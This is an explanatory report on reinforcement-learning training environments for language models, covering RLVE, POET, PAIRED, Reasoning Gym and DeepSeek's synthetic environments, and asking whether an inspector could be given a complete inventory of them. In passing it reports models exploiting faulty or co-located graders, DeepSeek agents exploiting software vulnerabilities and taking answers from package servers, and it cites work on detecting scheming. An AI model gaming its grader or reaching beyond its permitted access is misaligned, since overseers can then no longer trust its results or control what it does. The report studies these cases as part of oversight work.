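# Generated training environments and whether an inventory of them can be complete

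## What an inventory of training environments is and what would make it complete

A training environment is a program that presents an AI model with a situation, updates it in response to the model's actions, and scores those actions with a number called a reward. Developers use these environments to train large language models to fix software, operate websites and search the web. An inventory of training environments would be a list that a developer declares to an inspector, such as a regulator, treaty body or auditor. It could help to enforce a rule that permits AI tools but forbids autonomous agents, because an inspector could see from the environments what kind of behaviour the training rewarded.

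However, programs and models now produce many environments, some of them during training, and nobody can list those in advance. How much this matters depends on what each entry in the inventory has to name, and on whether one entry can describe a class of environments in place of separate entries for its members.

### How a model learns from an environment

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be ordinary code, such as a set of software tests, or a second language model that marks the attempt against a rubric. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the business for an article published by the research group Epoch AI, treat the grader as part of the task.

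One algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works by comparison. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm gives each attempt an advantage, which sets how strongly the update encourages or discourages what the model did. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the advantage of attempt i as

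A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + δ)

where r_i is the attempt's reward, μ the average reward of the group, σ the standard deviation and δ a small constant that keeps the division stable. Suppose a model tries a programming task eight times, passes the tests twice (reward 1) and fails six times (reward 0). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

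Developers care a good deal about how difficult tasks are. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to succeed on a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the pass rate reaches around 70%, developers may need to replace the task with a harder one. The model's progress therefore affects which tasks developers use in training, even if the stock of tasks stays the same.

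The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a small example, a tutorial based on the word game Wordle. The tutorial uses OpenEnv, a common interface for training environments. The training software calls a function named reset, and the environment starts a game with a hidden five-letter word. A second function, step, takes the model's guess and returns a numeric reward, a flag for whether the game is over, and feedback on which letters are correct, misplaced or absent. The calls to step repeat until the model finds the word or uses up its six guesses.

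The *environment* here is the program with its rules of play. The *task* is the goal set within it, to find the hidden word in six guesses. An *instance* is one game, such as the one whose hidden word is "crane". If the program picks words at random using a *seed*, a number that fixes its random choices, the same seed produces the same game. The *grader* is the code that turns guesses into rewards. A developer could replace it without changing anything else, for example to reward each correct letter instead of only the win.

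Li and colleagues formally define an environment as having a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). It also has a set of possible observations, a function that determines which of them the model receives, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count less. In Wordle, the hidden word is part of the state, but the model doesn't observe it. An inspector would probably look first at A and R, since A shows whether the model could run programs or only write an answer, and R shows what was rewarded.

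### Why an inspector would want the list

Under a tools-only rule, a developer could build AI that answers questions or does a bounded job at a person's request, but not AI that pursues goals on its own for long periods. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration by the campaign group Stop the Race to Replace Humans that is open for public signature, makes a similar distinction. It favours "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" and calls for review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that is not obviously controllable, but it does not call for an outright ban on such systems.

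Developers would have a reason to break a tools-only rule. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI confined to computation in support of humans will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than AI that acts on its own. If that is right, the rule forbids the more profitable product, and an inspector would want evidence of compliance beyond the developer's own assurance.

Tests of the finished model would supply some evidence of agency, but agency is a matter of degree. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), it depends on the range of actions open to a system, how goal-directed it is and how intelligent it is. The same paper notes that developers typically train modern agentic systems by reward maximisation, so the training can also supply evidence. A model rewarded for solving single-answer algebra problems was trained differently from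 one rewarded for running a simulated company's accounts for hundreds of steps. Agentic training, which rewards a model for pursuing goals over many steps with tools, should show up in an honest inventory.

Each entry would need enough detail to show the regularities across an environment's instances. The paper recounts a video-game experiment in which an agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. An inventory entry reading "platform game, reward for collecting the coin" would have been accurate, but an inspector would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it about the agent's goal, because the coin's usual position had shaped that goal.

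Even a detailed inventory would miss some agents. As the paper also points out, a user can turn a non-agentic model into an agent after training by asking it what to do next and feeding the results back to it. An inspector would need other ways to detect these agents.

No known proposal would require developers to list their reinforcement-learning environments, so the inventory is hypothetical for now. The closest is *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo argues that outsiders should examine how a model's training unfolded, including the environments, the reward signals and the model's recorded attempts. The purpose is to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and Apollo does not ask for a list of environments. In a footnote, it grants that regulation could in principle make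 the assessments mandatory, but it does not expect that to happen in time.

Apollo also distinguishes two kinds of secret. Some information is valuable only in bulk, so a developer can protect it by limiting how much leaves its computers. Other information fits in a few sentences, and nobody can take it back once an evaluator has learned it. Apollo puts the sources of reinforcement-learning data in the second group. A full inventory would consist largely of such facts, so developers would probably resist it even if they had nothing to hide from the inspector.

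Existing disclosure law focuses on datasets. California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024 and effective January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to disclose details of their training datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2025) interprets "data" in the act as any item used in training. On that reading, the law might cover an environment's files, but an inspector could read a description of them without learning which actions the model could take or what earned a reward. A draft treaty instead calls for declarations in advance.

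### What counts as one environment, and what counts as use

In July 2026 Prime Intellect released a collection of ready-made training material for software engineering, command-line work and web research. The title of its announcement, *Scaling Agentic RL*, gives the size as more than 365,000 environments. The figures in the company's table count tasks and add up to about 364,700. Counting the release in other units gives very different totals.

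| Unit | Number in the release | What one entry would name |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | 23 | A named collection, such as SWE-smith |
| Image | about 135,000 | A stored copy of the files and software from which an isolated computer starts |
| Task | about 365,000 | One question or job, with its scoring |

A developer who trained on the whole release could list 23 names and truthfully call the list complete. An inspector who wanted every task listed would get about 365,000 entries, which would take roughly three working years to read at a minute each. Common usage doesn't settle which list is right. Barber and Denain found that some people call a single container (a packaged, isolated set of software) with one task an environment, while others use the word for a collection of containers with many tasks. A simulated spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment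 often has just one.

You also can't tell from a task set's name what it contains. SWE-rebench-V2 has 32,079 programming tasks in its raw form, but Prime Intellect's software by default loads a version with 6,275, left after checks removed broken and unreliable tasks. Its makers keep adding tasks from new changes to public code, so the same name may refer to different tasks next year. WideSeek comes in three overlapping portions of 20,000 examples each, so counting rows would give 60,000, but it contains 44,632 different questions. An inventory by name would need to include at least each set's version, and preferably a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

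The way Prime Intellect divides an environment poses a harder problem for a tools-only rule. Its software has separate layers for the task set, the harness (the program that runs the model on a task and can supply its tools) and the runtime, where the work takes place. Seven of the eight search sets don't include a search tool and rely on the harness for one.

An inspector might find the entry "BrowseComp, 1,266 questions" on a developer's list. Those questions train a model to carry out long searches on its own if it has a web-browsing harness, but they are a very hard quiz if it has no tools. The entry is correct in both cases, so the inspector cannot tell from it whether the developer broke the rule. An inventory used to check compliance would therefore have to list each task set together with its harness, which multiplies the entries again.

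"Used in training" also needs a definition. Barber and Denain describe developers who run a model in an environment, keep its successful attempts and then train on those recordings by imitation. One model could make all the attempts while a second learned agentic behaviour only from the recordings, and the second model's list of reinforcement-learning environments would be empty. Abandoned work complicates the definition too. In one of Apollo's examples, a developer discovers that a model is exploiting a faulty grader, repairs the grader and restarts the run from a point before the exploitation began. The faulty version did not directly affect the final weights, but what the developer saw there influenced everything after it. A sensible definition would probably count every environment whose results shaped the final weights through rewards or imitation, and would put abandoned branches in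 a separate record.

An inspector might find omissions among the environments a developer buys by comparing the inventory with contracts and invoices, but environments that a program generates inside the company leave no invoices. The trade is large enough to make the comparison worthwhile for purchased environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, and their interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. But one founder they spoke to doubted that sellers could say how customers divide their use of environments between reinforcement learning and producing recordings.

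### Lists and rules

An inventory can name its members one by one or give a rule that determines them. For Wordle, a developer could declare every hidden word or declare "the words in this file", and the two are equivalent as long as the inspector has the file. In Prime Intellect's task sets, a short configuration names a dataset, a portion of it and a filter, and the software returns the tasks that match. Anyone with the same data and the same version of the software can run the rule to produce the list.

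As a set of environments grows, inspecting every member can become impractical even when checking whether something belongs is easy. "Any string of five letters" is a shorter declaration than a file of words, and it covers 11,881,376 possible games. An inspector can instantly check whether a given game belongs, but will never look at more than a sample. Seeded generators written by people present a similar problem, though their products are far more complicated. The older terminology of reinforcement learning already tends to describe environments by rules. Barber and Denain explain in a note that an environment in this terminology includes a probability distribution over starting states, and a task is one particular starting state.

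A list is complete if every environment used in training appears on it, counted in whatever unit the inspector has chosen. A rule is complete if it covers every environment used, which is much easier to achieve because the developer can widen the rule. The rule "any program that runs on a computer" would always be complete, but an inspector would learn nothing from it. In a tools-only regime, declaring a rule is useful to the extent that the rule excludes things the regime forbids, such as access to the open internet or tasks beyond a certain number of steps, and that someone can verify the exclusion.

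How much of a training system an inventory could capture depends on what is fixed before training, what changes during it, and who writes the grader.

A developer could declare in advance whatever is fixed before training. This might be a file of finished tasks, the code of a generator, a range of permitted settings, or only the instructions given to a model that will write the tasks later. These differ greatly in how much they reveal, but a developer could call any of them "the environment".

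The declaration may cover some changes during training but not others. Li and colleagues describe environments that become harder as the model improves, which a declared range of difficulty could cover. They also describe methods that add new scenarios or entirely new structures during training, and environments that consist of a neural network whose parameters change. A developer could declare in advance that such additions or changes will happen, but not what they will be.

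An inventory should include a separate question about the grader because the reward can depart from the stated task. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that in an OpenEnv environment for drawing a pelican and a bicycle, structural checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even when the model had not learned to draw the bird. People wrote those checks, so an inspector could have read them beforehand and perhaps spotted the gap. If a model writes the grader during training, an inspector can read it only afterwards. Reading the grader may not be enough, so an inspector would also want to know where it runs. Prime Intellect has seen models in its own training runs exploit weaknesses in the grading, which takes place on the same isolated computer where the model works. It now withholds the grading material until scoring time and plans to move the grading to a separate machine.

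## Generators written by people: RLVE and its predecessors

Procedural generation means producing content with a program that follows fixed rules and makes random choices. Game designers use it to create levels, and AI developers use it to create training tasks. For example, a one-page program can draw ten integers from 0 to 99, prompt a model to sort them, sort them itself, and reward the model if the two lists match. Each of the ten positions can hold any of 100 values, so there are 100^10, or 10^20, instances, which would take about three trillion years to read at one per second.

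The same inspector could read the page of code in a few minutes and learn what all the instances have in common. In each one, the model can only write a list of numbers, gets the reward only if the order is right, and has no tools or second turn. For a tools-only rule, these shared features matter more than the numbers in a particular instance.

A developer could still identify the exact instances for an inspector. If the training used the seeds from 1 to 50,000, for example, the developer could specify all 50,000 questions by declaring the seeds, the parameter ranges (ten integers, each from 0 to 99) and a hash of the code. The hash only proves that two people have the same file, so the developer would also have to hand over the code. The inspector would need the same version of the programming language too, because another version's random-number routine could turn the same seed into different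 numbers.

The seeds can make the declaration much narrower than the task description. If the program accepts only 32-bit seeds, there are about 4.3 billion of them, so it can produce at most about one in 23 billion of the possible lists.

### Reasoning Gym: settings chosen in advance

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of more than 100 generators of this kind, each with its own grader. The subjects include algebra, logic, graph theory and common games. Some parameters control difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph. Others change a problem's structure, such as the depth of a proof, or only its presentation, such as variable names.

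An example in the library's guide, *reasoning gym*, uses one line of code to request ten tasks from seed 42. The settings above that line assign two thirds of the tasks to a leg-counting generator and the rest to a generator that displays words of four to six letters in decorative lettering. Changing ten tasks to ten million would add six characters to the line.

A declaration would need to include those settings as well as the generators' names. When Stojanovski and colleagues switched from easy to hard settings, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 71.9% on the code tasks and 33.8% on the graph tasks. Two developers could therefore declare the same generator but train on problems of very different difficulty.

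In most of their training experiments, Stojanovski and colleagues sampled uniformly from the tasks they had chosen. A developer who trained this way could declare the generators, settings, proportions and seeds before training began, and the declaration would describe the data the model would train on. It would be less useful for predicting what the model would learn, because training on algorithmic tasks alone raised a small model's accuracy on algebra from about 24% to 53%, and on geometry from about 1% to 23%.

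Stojanovski and colleagues also tried a simple automatic curriculum on a task in which the model had to spell words backwards. Training began with three-letter words, and the length increased when performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. This model learned faster than one that saw all word lengths from the start, and ended up more accurate even on the longest words. A developer could have declared the 70% rule in advance, but not the step at which four-letter words would first appear.

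Large developers also use this kind of material. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for NeMo Gym, its software for training environments, list an integration with Reasoning Gym in version 0.2.0. NVIDIA released that version alongside its Nemotron 3 Super model, together with the reinforcement-learning environments and datasets from the model's training. NVIDIA disclosed these voluntarily, after the training.

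### RLVE: difficulty that follows the learner

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) applies an automatic curriculum to 400 environments at once, all of which the authors wrote by hand. The name stands for reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments. Each environment is a tuple E = (I, P, R), where I is a question template, P is a program that generates problems and R is a program that grades answers. An integer d, starting at 0, sets the difficulty. The generator draws parameters p from a distribution P_d that depends on d, and the template turns them into a question.

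In the sorting environment, a list at level d has roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers, which is about three at level 0, nine at level 12 and 20 at level 20. The grader gives −1 for an answer it cannot read and −0.5 for a list of the wrong length. Otherwise the reward is (x/N)^10, where N is the length of the list and x is the number of correct positions. A model that gets nine of ten positions right earns about 0.35, compared with 1 for a perfect answer.

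Many of the environments rely on problems that are easier to check than to solve. To make a calculus question, the generator produces a function F and differentiates it with standard software. The model must then find a function with that derivative. The grader differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the derivative in the question, so nobody has to write an integration program. To make a Sudoku, the generator shuffles a completed grid and blanks out some cells.

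RLVE keeps a separate difficulty range for each environment, from a lower level ℓ to an upper level h, and both start at 0. During training it repeats the following steps:

1. It picks an environment at random, with equal chances for all, and then a level at random between ℓ and h.
2. The generator makes a problem at that level, and the model attempts it 16 times.
3. If the problem came from level h, the software adds the attempts to a running count of successes and failures.
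4. Once the count reaches 128 attempts, the software checks the success rate. If it is at least 90%, h rises by one. The count then starts again from zero in either case.
5. If the range now spans more than four levels, ℓ rises to h − 3.

A model that has reached level 12 in an environment therefore gets problems only from levels 9 to 12. RLVE sets no maximum for h, so the problems keep getting harder as long as the model keeps succeeding and the developer keeps paying for computing time.

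Zeng and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with fixed difficulty ranges by training a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and, separately, on multiplication. With levels 0 to 1, the model eventually mastered all the problems, and the share it could still learn from fell to zero. When the top level was too hard for the model, that share stayed above zero but was well below the share under the adaptive rule. In the widest range, 0 to 100, the model could not answer the hardest sorting problems because, by the formula above, a list at level 100 would hold about 41,000 numbers, and the model could write at most 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer.

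Zeng and colleagues' experiment with 256 environments and four models is more directly relevant to declarations. After 400 training steps, the upper difficulty levels ranged from 0, in environments where the model had never reached 90%, to 12. They then trained the same models on the same environments with a fixed range of 0 to 20, which covers every level the adaptive runs had used. The models trained on the fixed range consistently did worse. So a developer could truthfully declare "256 environments, levels 0 to 20" for both kinds of training, even though the resulting models would differ.

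The number of environments also mattered. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested them on 50 held-out ones. Each larger collection gave better results for all four models. A single environment can already generate unlimited problems, so the gain came from variety rather than the amount of data. This gives an inspector a reason to care about the list of environments, which is short and available in advance, even if nobody ever lists the individual problems.

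The largest RLVE test started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original dataset of about 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points and took about 1,100 hours of H100 processor time. Continuing with the original dataset raised the score by 0.49 points in about 3,600 hours. The models tested had at most 7 billion parameters, and the gains may differ for frontier models. But the result gives developers a reason to adjust difficulty to the learner, which means the problems can't all be listed in advance.

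Others have taken up the approach. *TRON* (2026) has 520 procedural environments for reasoning about images, each with its own curriculum. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use RLVE as a fixed-environment baseline for a system that writes new environments as it trains.

### The origins: POET and PAIRED

Letting the learner's progress determine its environments is an idea that predates its use with language models. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tried it with a simulated two-legged walker that had to cross an obstacle course. POET keeps a population of courses, each paired with a small neural network that controls the walker. The first course is flat ground.

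Periodically, POET makes new courses by randomly changing the parameters of existing ones. It uses a course for this only if the course's walker scores at least 200, which usually means that the walker reaches the end. POET generates up to 512 candidates, tests walkers on them and rejects any candidate on which the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to the candidates that differ most from earlier courses. When the population exceeds its maximum size, POET removes the oldest courses.

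Five parameters describe the terrain in POET: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness. Each has a maximum, such as 10 for gap width. The parameter values define a range of possible courses, and a seed selects one of them. Wang and colleagues store the seed with each course to reproduce it exactly. A five-row table and a seed are therefore enough to describe any course POET can make.

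However, the table shows little about how a walker learned its skills. POET regularly tests whether a walker from one course does better on another course than the walker already there, and if so, it copies the better walker's network to that course. A walker that now crosses wide gaps may have ancestors that trained on stumps or rough ground. An inventory for that walker would have to include the courses its ancestors trained on. Wang and colleagues stress that nobody can predict which courses will turn out to be useful steps.

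The route greatly affected the results. Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each one, with five attempts per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while a course counts as solved at 230. Walkers lose 100 points for falling, and the new ones had learned to stop in front of an obstacle and stand still.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced POET's random changes with a network that learns to design levels. In their method, PAIRED, the developer supplies an environment with some parameters left open, such as the positions of the walls in a grid. A network called the adversary fills them in. The *protagonist* is the agent that the developer wants to train, and the *antagonist* is a second agent that attempts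 the same level. The adversary's reward is the regret:

REGRET(θ) = U_θ(antagonist) − U_θ(protagonist)

Here θ is the level's parameters, and U_θ is the total reward an agent earns in the level, with later rewards counting less. The antagonist also trains to increase the regret, while the protagonist trains to reduce it. In practice, each agent makes several attempts, and the calculation uses the antagonist's best result and the protagonist's average.

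One alternative, minimax training, rewards the adversary whenever the protagonist does badly. The adversary can then succeed by walling off the goal, and the protagonist learns nothing. The invented figures below show how regret changes this. An agent earns up to 1 for reaching the goal, and less if it takes longer.

| Level | Antagonist's reward | Protagonist's reward | Regret | Minimax reward for the adversary |
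|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Long maze that only the antagonist solves | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Short maze that only the antagonist solves | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Under minimax training, the level with the walled-off goal is as good for the adversary as any other. Under regret, that level gives the adversary no reward, because the antagonist fails too. The adversary's best choice is then the short maze, so it tends to pick the easiest level that the protagonist cannot yet solve. Once the protagonist has learned that level, the adversary has to find a harder one. Regret discourages unsolvable levels without forbidding them, and it also gives no reward for a solvable level that neither agent has learned to solve.

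Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together are doing as well as they can, the protagonist has minimised its worst-case regret. They acknowledge that training with several agents doesn't always reach an equilibrium, but in their experiments PAIRED still worked better than the alternatives. They tested agents on human-designed levels that the agents had never seen. PAIRED agents solved one difficult level, called Labyrinth, in 40% of trials and another, called Maze, in 18%. Minimax agents managed 10% and 0%, and agents trained on randomly placed walls solved neither.

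Someone reading the description of this environment would have found a grid, a goal and some movable walls. A ten-by-ten grid has 2^100 possible layouts, or about 10^30, if each square can be open or blocked. Some of these layouts are mazes, but a random draw would almost never produce one. The adversary produced maze-like levels even though Dennis and colleagues never gave the system a definition of a maze.

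PAIRED is therefore harder to declare than RLVE, although both work within a space that people have fully described. RLVE's rule for choosing levels is a few lines long, and an inspector can read it. PAIRED's adversary is a neural network that changes throughout training, so a developer could declare its reward and starting weights but not which levels it will later produce. Liu and colleagues, who estimate regret by measuring how much a hint helps a model, describe the design spaces of such earlier methods as small and fixed.

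### What a developer could declare

Much of an inventory already exists for RLVE. Zeng and colleagues list the names of all 400 environments and have published the code. The names alone would not help an inspector much, because some, such as KUR, MYJ and WIL, mean nothing to an outsider, and VirusSynthesis sounds alarming. But according to Hugging Face's *Ecom-RLVE*, a post about an extension of the method, all 400 are single-turn text puzzles, which an inspector could confirm from the code.

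The table below separates what a developer could supply before an RLVE run from what becomes known only during it.

| Item | In RLVE | When a developer could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Environments and graders | 400 programs | Before training |
| Rule for raising difficulty | One level up at 90% success, with a four-level window | Before training |
| Highest permitted level | None | Before training, if the developer sets one |
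| Levels reached | 0 to 12 after 400 steps, in the 256-environment experiment | During or after training |
| Problems that changed the weights | Those on which the 16 attempts earned differing rewards | During or after training |

The levels reached depend on how well the model performs, so the only sure way to find them is to train it. They are easy to record, though. In the experiment with 256 environments, no upper level rose more than 12 times, so a log of every rise for one model would have at most 3,072 entries.

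The last row of the table complicates any definition of "used in training". RLVE's training software generates more problems than it needs and discards those on which all 16 attempts earn the same reward, since the model would learn nothing from them. Results on the discarded problems still count towards the success rate that raises the difficulty, so a discarded problem can affect which problems come next without directly changing the weights. If the inspector wanted to know what had shaped the model, a list of all the problems generated would be too broad, but a list of only the problems kept would leave out part of the reason they were selected.

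Seeds are simpler. *RlveGym Environment*, the guide to a packaged version of the suite, explains that a developer starts an environment by giving its name, a difficulty level and an initial seed, which then rises by one with each new problem. A developer who started the sorting environment at level 2 with seed 10 and generated 1,000 problems could identify them as "Sorting, level 2, seeds 10 to 1,009", together with the version of the code. The developer would know the range of seeds in advance only if they had fixed the number of problems. In this package the difficulty is also a starting setting, so the training software would have to supply the rule that raises it.

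RLVE would probably be acceptable under a tools-only rule. Its model writes one answer per problem and cannot run programs, because Zeng and colleagues wanted it to work through each problem by reasoning. An inspector could verify this for all 400 environments without looking at any individual problems. The lack of a ceiling on difficulty seems fairly harmless here, since giving the model a longer list of numbers to sort, for example, doesn't change the kind of task.

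That may not hold in other environments. Hugging Face describes eight hand-written shopping environments that use RLVE's adaptive difficulty but train a model to act as a shop assistant over several turns. The model searches a catalogue, asks the customer questions and changes the contents of a cart, and a program checks the result. One difficulty number controls 12 settings. Between levels 0 and 12, the customer's requirements rise from two to eight, and the share of items that go out of stock during the conversation rises from zero to 50%. Other settings control how many turns and tool calls the model gets. If a tools-only rule limited the number of steps, an inspector would have to know the maximum value of each of these settings, which might not exist in a curriculum with no top level.

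A seed also determines less of an instance in the shopping environments than in the sorting example, where it fixes the entire question before the model does anything. In the shopping environments, a second language model writes the customer's messages and responds to what the shop assistant does. A seed could fix what the customer wants to buy, but the rest of the conversation would depend on both models. The developer could name the customer model in advance, but would have to record its messages once they were written.

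People wrote the code for all of these environments, which is why an inspector could read it before training. Zeng and colleagues tried having frontier models write environments, but in 2025 they had trouble getting good ones without human help. They found it hard to ensure that the questions were unambiguous, the generators reliably produced valid and varied problems, and the graders could handle the different ways a model might answer.

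## Environments written by a model before training: DeepSeek-V3.2

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2025) announced its V3.2 model on December 1 as one built for agents. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), describes how an AI agent wrote 1,827 environments for the model's training. DeepSeek made the agent write a working solution to each of its own tasks, and discarded tasks that a model never solved. In the same year, Zeng and colleagues had trouble getting models to write good environments without human help.

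An inventory could include all of these environments, because their number is finite and the agent finished writing them before any model trained on them. Inspecting them is harder than listing them, because having a model write an environment costs far less than having a person check one.

### How the agent builds an environment

DeepSeek's agent works through the following steps:

1. It receives a category of task, such as planning a trip, and an isolated computer with a command line and a search tool. It finds or invents the data it needs and stores them in a database.
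2. It writes a set of tools for the category, each of which is a function in code.
3. It proposes an easy task, together with one Python function that solves the task and another that checks the solution. If the solution fails the check, the agent rewrites either function until it passes.
4. It makes the task harder in stages and updates both functions each time. If the tools are no longer sufficient, it adds more.

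The solving function can call the tools and do calculations, but it cannot read the database directly. A working solution therefore shows that a model with the same tools could complete the task.

In DeepSeek's example, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The conditions for the second day depend on the price of the hotel. If the room costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. Cheaper hotels have looser conditions. There are many possible itineraries, but a short program can check whether a given one meets the conditions.

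An inspector could understand this task quite easily. The model has 15 tools, of which 14 look up information such as hotels or the weather and one submits the answer, so it can't book anything. But the task rewards the model for planning over a series of tool calls, so a strict tools-only rule might still forbid it as agentic training.

The agent produced thousands of combinations of environment, tools, task and grader. DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning on them with V3.2 and kept only the tasks the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left the 1,827 environments, with 4,417 tasks between them. A task the model solves 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of passing this filter (1 − 0.99^100), and a task it solves 3% of the time has about a 95% chance. The filter should remove most impossible tasks, but it would keep a task whose grader accepts the model's wrong answers.

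The filter also affects when a developer could file the list. Before the filtering run, DeepSeek could have declared the thousands of candidates but not the 4,417 tasks that the filter would keep. The model probably learned little from the discarded tasks, since none of its attempts at them succeeded, but a cautious inspector would want them on a separate list.

### What the 85,000 prompts cover

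DeepSeek summarises its synthetic training data as more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. The prompts cover four types of task, but only the general tasks use the 1,827 environments.

| Type of task | Prompts | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real web search | Written by models |
| Coding | 24,667 | Real code projects | Taken from the internet |
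| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real programming notebook | Taken from the internet |
| General | 4,417 | Written by a model | Written by a model |
| Total | 85,267 | | |

The general tasks make up about 5% of the prompts. The figure of 1,827 also leaves out the tens of thousands of coding environments DeepSeek built, so an inspector who took it as the size of the whole inventory would be too low by a factor of more than ten. Each coding environment pairs a problem reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with the change that fixed it. An agent installed the software, and DeepSeek accepted the environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others.

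For the search tasks, models wrote questions about obscure subjects. DeepSeek kept a question with a checkable answer only if a verifying agent confirmed the reference answer and found that all the other agents' answers were wrong. The model being trained looks for the answer with a real search service, so a developer could list every question in advance but not the pages the model would find, which depend on when it searches.

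### Training on the synthetic tasks alone

To check whether the general tasks were difficult enough, DeepSeek tested four models on 50 of them, chosen at random. V3.2-Exp, the model that had written the tasks, solved 12% on a single attempt. GPT-5 Thinking did best, with 62%. With four attempts at each task, V3.2-Exp solved 26% and GPT-5 Thinking solved 82%. A model can therefore write tasks that it usually fails, presumably because it builds them in stages and already has the solution.

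In a second experiment, DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 that had not yet had any reinforcement learning and trained it only on the general tasks. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use: Tau2Bench, which simulates customer service, and MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which involve a range of software services. V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning had covered only search and code, did not improve on these tests. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't fully controlled, but it suggests that the smallest of the four task types taught a skill that the two largest did not. An inspector who read only the largest entries in the inventory could therefore miss the training that mattered most for general agency.

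### DeepSeek's later models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek adapted the V3.2 pipeline to train specialist models for its next series. For the released models, DeepSeek replaced the last stage of reinforcement learning with distillation. In this distillation, each student model writes its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialist teachers give to each next word. As with a model that learns from another model's recordings, the student's own list of environments could be empty, so the inspector would also have to ask for the teachers' inventories.

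By September 2026, DeepSeek was also training models to write better tasks, rewarding tasks that were both difficult and correct. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company says it used no new training algorithm and attributes essentially all the gains from post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text and images, to better synthetic data and environments. If the same is true for other developers, environments would be among the most revealing things a developer could declare.

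Several agents now build each coding environment. One chooses a starting point in a code project and designs the tests, and another sets up the computer and removes any traces of the answer. Others attempt the task. An inspecting agent then looks for errors and ways to cheat the grader, and a repair agent fixes them. DeepSeek also rechecks a task's quality each time it uses the task in a new training run. A task could therefore change between runs while keeping the same name.

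The V4.1-Flash report adds two more difficulties for a list filed in advance. DeepSeek may change the mixture of datasets during the final distillation stage, so the declared proportions could soon be out of date. The model may also be able to do more than its listed tools suggest. During training, some agents exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, and some obtained answers from the servers that supply software packages. DeepSeek has tightened permissions and network access in response, but an inspector reading the original environments would probably not have noticed that either was possible.

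### The cost of writing and the cost of review

DeepSeek did not publish the cost of its environments, but two academic projects published theirs. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a pipeline that produced 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. People supplied only the names of 100 popular websites. A language model used these to generate 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop, and wrote ten tasks for each. For each scenario, it then wrote a database to support the tasks, tools for using the database, and code to help grade the results. When a program failed to run, the model received the error message and tried again, up to five times.

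Writing the environments with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $57.09 per 100 samples. If a sample means one environment, the full set cost about $570. The average environment has about 1,985 lines of code, and Wang and colleagues found no duplicate functions across environments, so a reviewer could not save time by skipping code they had already seen. Suppose the reviewer reads 400 lines an hour and is paid $100 an hour. Each environment would take about five hours and cost about $500 to review, compared with 57 cents to write. One person would need about two and a half years to read them all.

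The reviewer could not work out every reward from the code either. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 makes the final decision on whether an attempt succeeded, using evidence from the grading code. The paper uses this method because models trained with code-only grading did worse on its tests. But when GPT-5.1 judged 100 attempts five times each, its verdict changed in 9.2% of cases. An inventory entry would need to name the judging model and include its instructions, and even then the reviewer could not determine every reward from the files.

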